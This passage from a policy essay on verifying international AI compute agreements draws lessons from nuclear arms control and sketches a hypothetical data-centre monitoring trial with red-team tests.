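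A second reply is that preparation has to begin while an agreement still looks unlikely. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival's intentions uncertain. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign, but one that is unsure may take the risk, though only if monitoring is strong. The missile talks failed in 1983, resumed in 1985 and produced a treaty in 1987. Two years would be very little time to invent a monitoring system for data centres.

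Experts can also make pretexts harder to use. Daley suggests that the parties agree beforehand which ways of cheating a test must cover, disclose who paid for the test, have others repeat it, and publish its range of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trust could handle more sensitive tests and release its conclusions without revealing how to cheat. Opponents could still demand near-certainty, but they would find it harder to present every possible way of cheating as a newly discovered flaw.

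### Gaps in the nuclear comparison

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty could measure neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model will do harm. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) finds that monitoring has to be more intrusive when permitted and forbidden uses are harder to tell apart. This is a problem for AI because the same chips can train a medical model and a tool for cyberattacks.

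But chips do give physical signs, such as the power they draw, and inspectors can account for the hours they run. Seismic waves were not a very clear signal in 1958 either. These points support verifying rules about the amount and kind of computing, but not rules about how a model behaves. Harack and colleagues therefore expect much less progress on verifying rules for AI weapons than for data centres. An expert group would do best to start with data centres.

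*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and collects the main criticisms of doing so. Critics such as Kaushik and Sepasspour object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Others stress that it is digital and hard to detect, or that people still disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike, because failures also offer lessons. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China might see an AI agreement drafted in Washington the same way. Hatz's argument is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that nuclear methods would work on AI.

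Baker does make that stronger claim, for rules on training with thousands of specialised chips. The report sorts the likely obstacles into secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents, and for each one identifies a nuclear agreement that dealt with a similar or worse problem. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear plants were, and the superpowers even told each other the locations of their missile bases. Safeguards began with research reactors and expanded later. But these successes come from different agreements, and an AI agreement would have to overcome all three obstacles at once. The argument also depends on preparations that governments had not made as of 2023.

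Baker relied on mechanisms built into new chips, but Harack and colleagues and Cankaya have since proposed equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres, which makes verification look easier. However, Harack and colleagues also assume that developers can spread a training run across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. That makes verification look harder, because inspectors could not concentrate on the largest sites. Baker's argument is still a reason to do the preparatory work, which remains unfinished.

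### Speed and the companies

The GSE worked for 20 years, but its best-known admirers among AI researchers do not suggest that an AI group take that long. Daley wants short cycles of testing and revision, which could begin with separate national or unofficial exercises. The GSE spent much of its time waiting for negotiations and for faster computers and communications, and its 1991 test collected data for only 42 days. Seismologists also had to wait for earthquakes, while AI engineers can stage a forbidden training run as a test whenever they have the chips. A group on a six-month cycle could probably keep its software up to date, but it could not make governments approve the results as quickly, and new secure chips would still take years.

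Governments led nuclear research, but in AI, companies own most of the important equipment and employ the people who understand it. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would therefore find it hard to hire these engineers and harder to keep them.

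Governments can still legally require companies to cooperate, as they do under the chemical weapons treaty and would under Daley's proposed agreement. Some people in the industry would welcome such an agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. But these employees cannot let inspectors into their employers' data centres, and a company may fear that inspections will help its competitors. Baker describes how the nuclear-weapon states eased other countries' fears of a commercial disadvantage by offering their own commercial plants for IAEA safeguards. The leading American and Chinese AI companies could likewise host the first trials.

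### An illustrative joint trial

This trial and its numbers are hypothetical. It follows the GSE's approach of using existing equipment and exchanging data at two levels. An American company, a Chinese company and a university in a third country each set aside 1,000 chips for 42 days. They run harmless work with published models so that a leak does no damage. Because the hosts are volunteers, the trial can test monitoring of declared sites but not the search for hidden ones.

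The claim to check is that no undeclared training run at this site used 10²² operations or more. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²² operations takes about 6,900 chip-hours, or about seven hours using every chip at the site.

Level I data go continuously to two analysis centres, one American and one Chinese. The data include the number of working chips, the site's power use, a list of declared jobs and hashes of the network traffic. The list would not be enough on its own, because it is self-reported. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives over-reliance on self-reporting as one possible reason the Biological Weapons Convention failed to expose the secret Soviet programme.

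Level II data never leave the site. When a centre finds a job suspicious or picks one at random, the operator loads the records that were hashed into a closed room, where computers supplied by each side repeat the work. The computers release only a verdict, "as declared" or "not as declared". The weights, training data, code and customers' information stay in the room.

A separate "red team", tasked with defeating the system, plants 60 violations on dates unknown to the analysts. Twenty are undeclared training runs, 20 are training runs labelled as inference and 20 are training runs split into small jobs on different days. The team also simulates accidental faults, such as a dead sensor or a mislabelled job. Lucid Computing, a startup, already operates a smaller testbed of this kind. According to Amodo, a government-funded red team controls its test plan and publishes the failures.

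The test includes 60 violations because a small test proves little. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, if the analysts caught ten out of ten, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74 percent. Catching all 60 would show a rate of at least 95 percent for this mix of violations. For any one of the three kinds, catching 20 out of 20 would show a rate of at least 86 percent.

A second red team receives everything that leaves the sites and tries to reconstruct weights and training data from it. The team also tries to identify which of four kinds of work the chips were doing in each of 40 protected jobs. Random guessing would get about ten right on average, and 16 or more only about 3 percent of the time.

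| Measurement | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Missed violations | More than 3 of the 60 |
| False alarms | More than 6 honest events still judged "not as declared" after a Level II check |
| Agreement between the centres | Different conclusions in more than 5 percent of cases |
| Warning time | More than 6 violations detected only after the run has finished |
| Secrecy | Any weights or training data recovered, or 16 or more protected jobs identified |
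| Burden on the host | Permitted work slowed by more than 5 percent |

Warning time matters because, as Daley points out, a system that detects a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model reveals the violation too late to serve as a warning.

The governments fix these limits before the trial starts. The experts then report the rates they measured at several alarm settings, without recommending a setting. If the two centres disagree as often as the seismologists' centres did in 1991, the group publishes that result and looks for the cause. Six months later, the group repeats the trial with the faults corrected, and this time each host secretly leaves some of its chips off the register.
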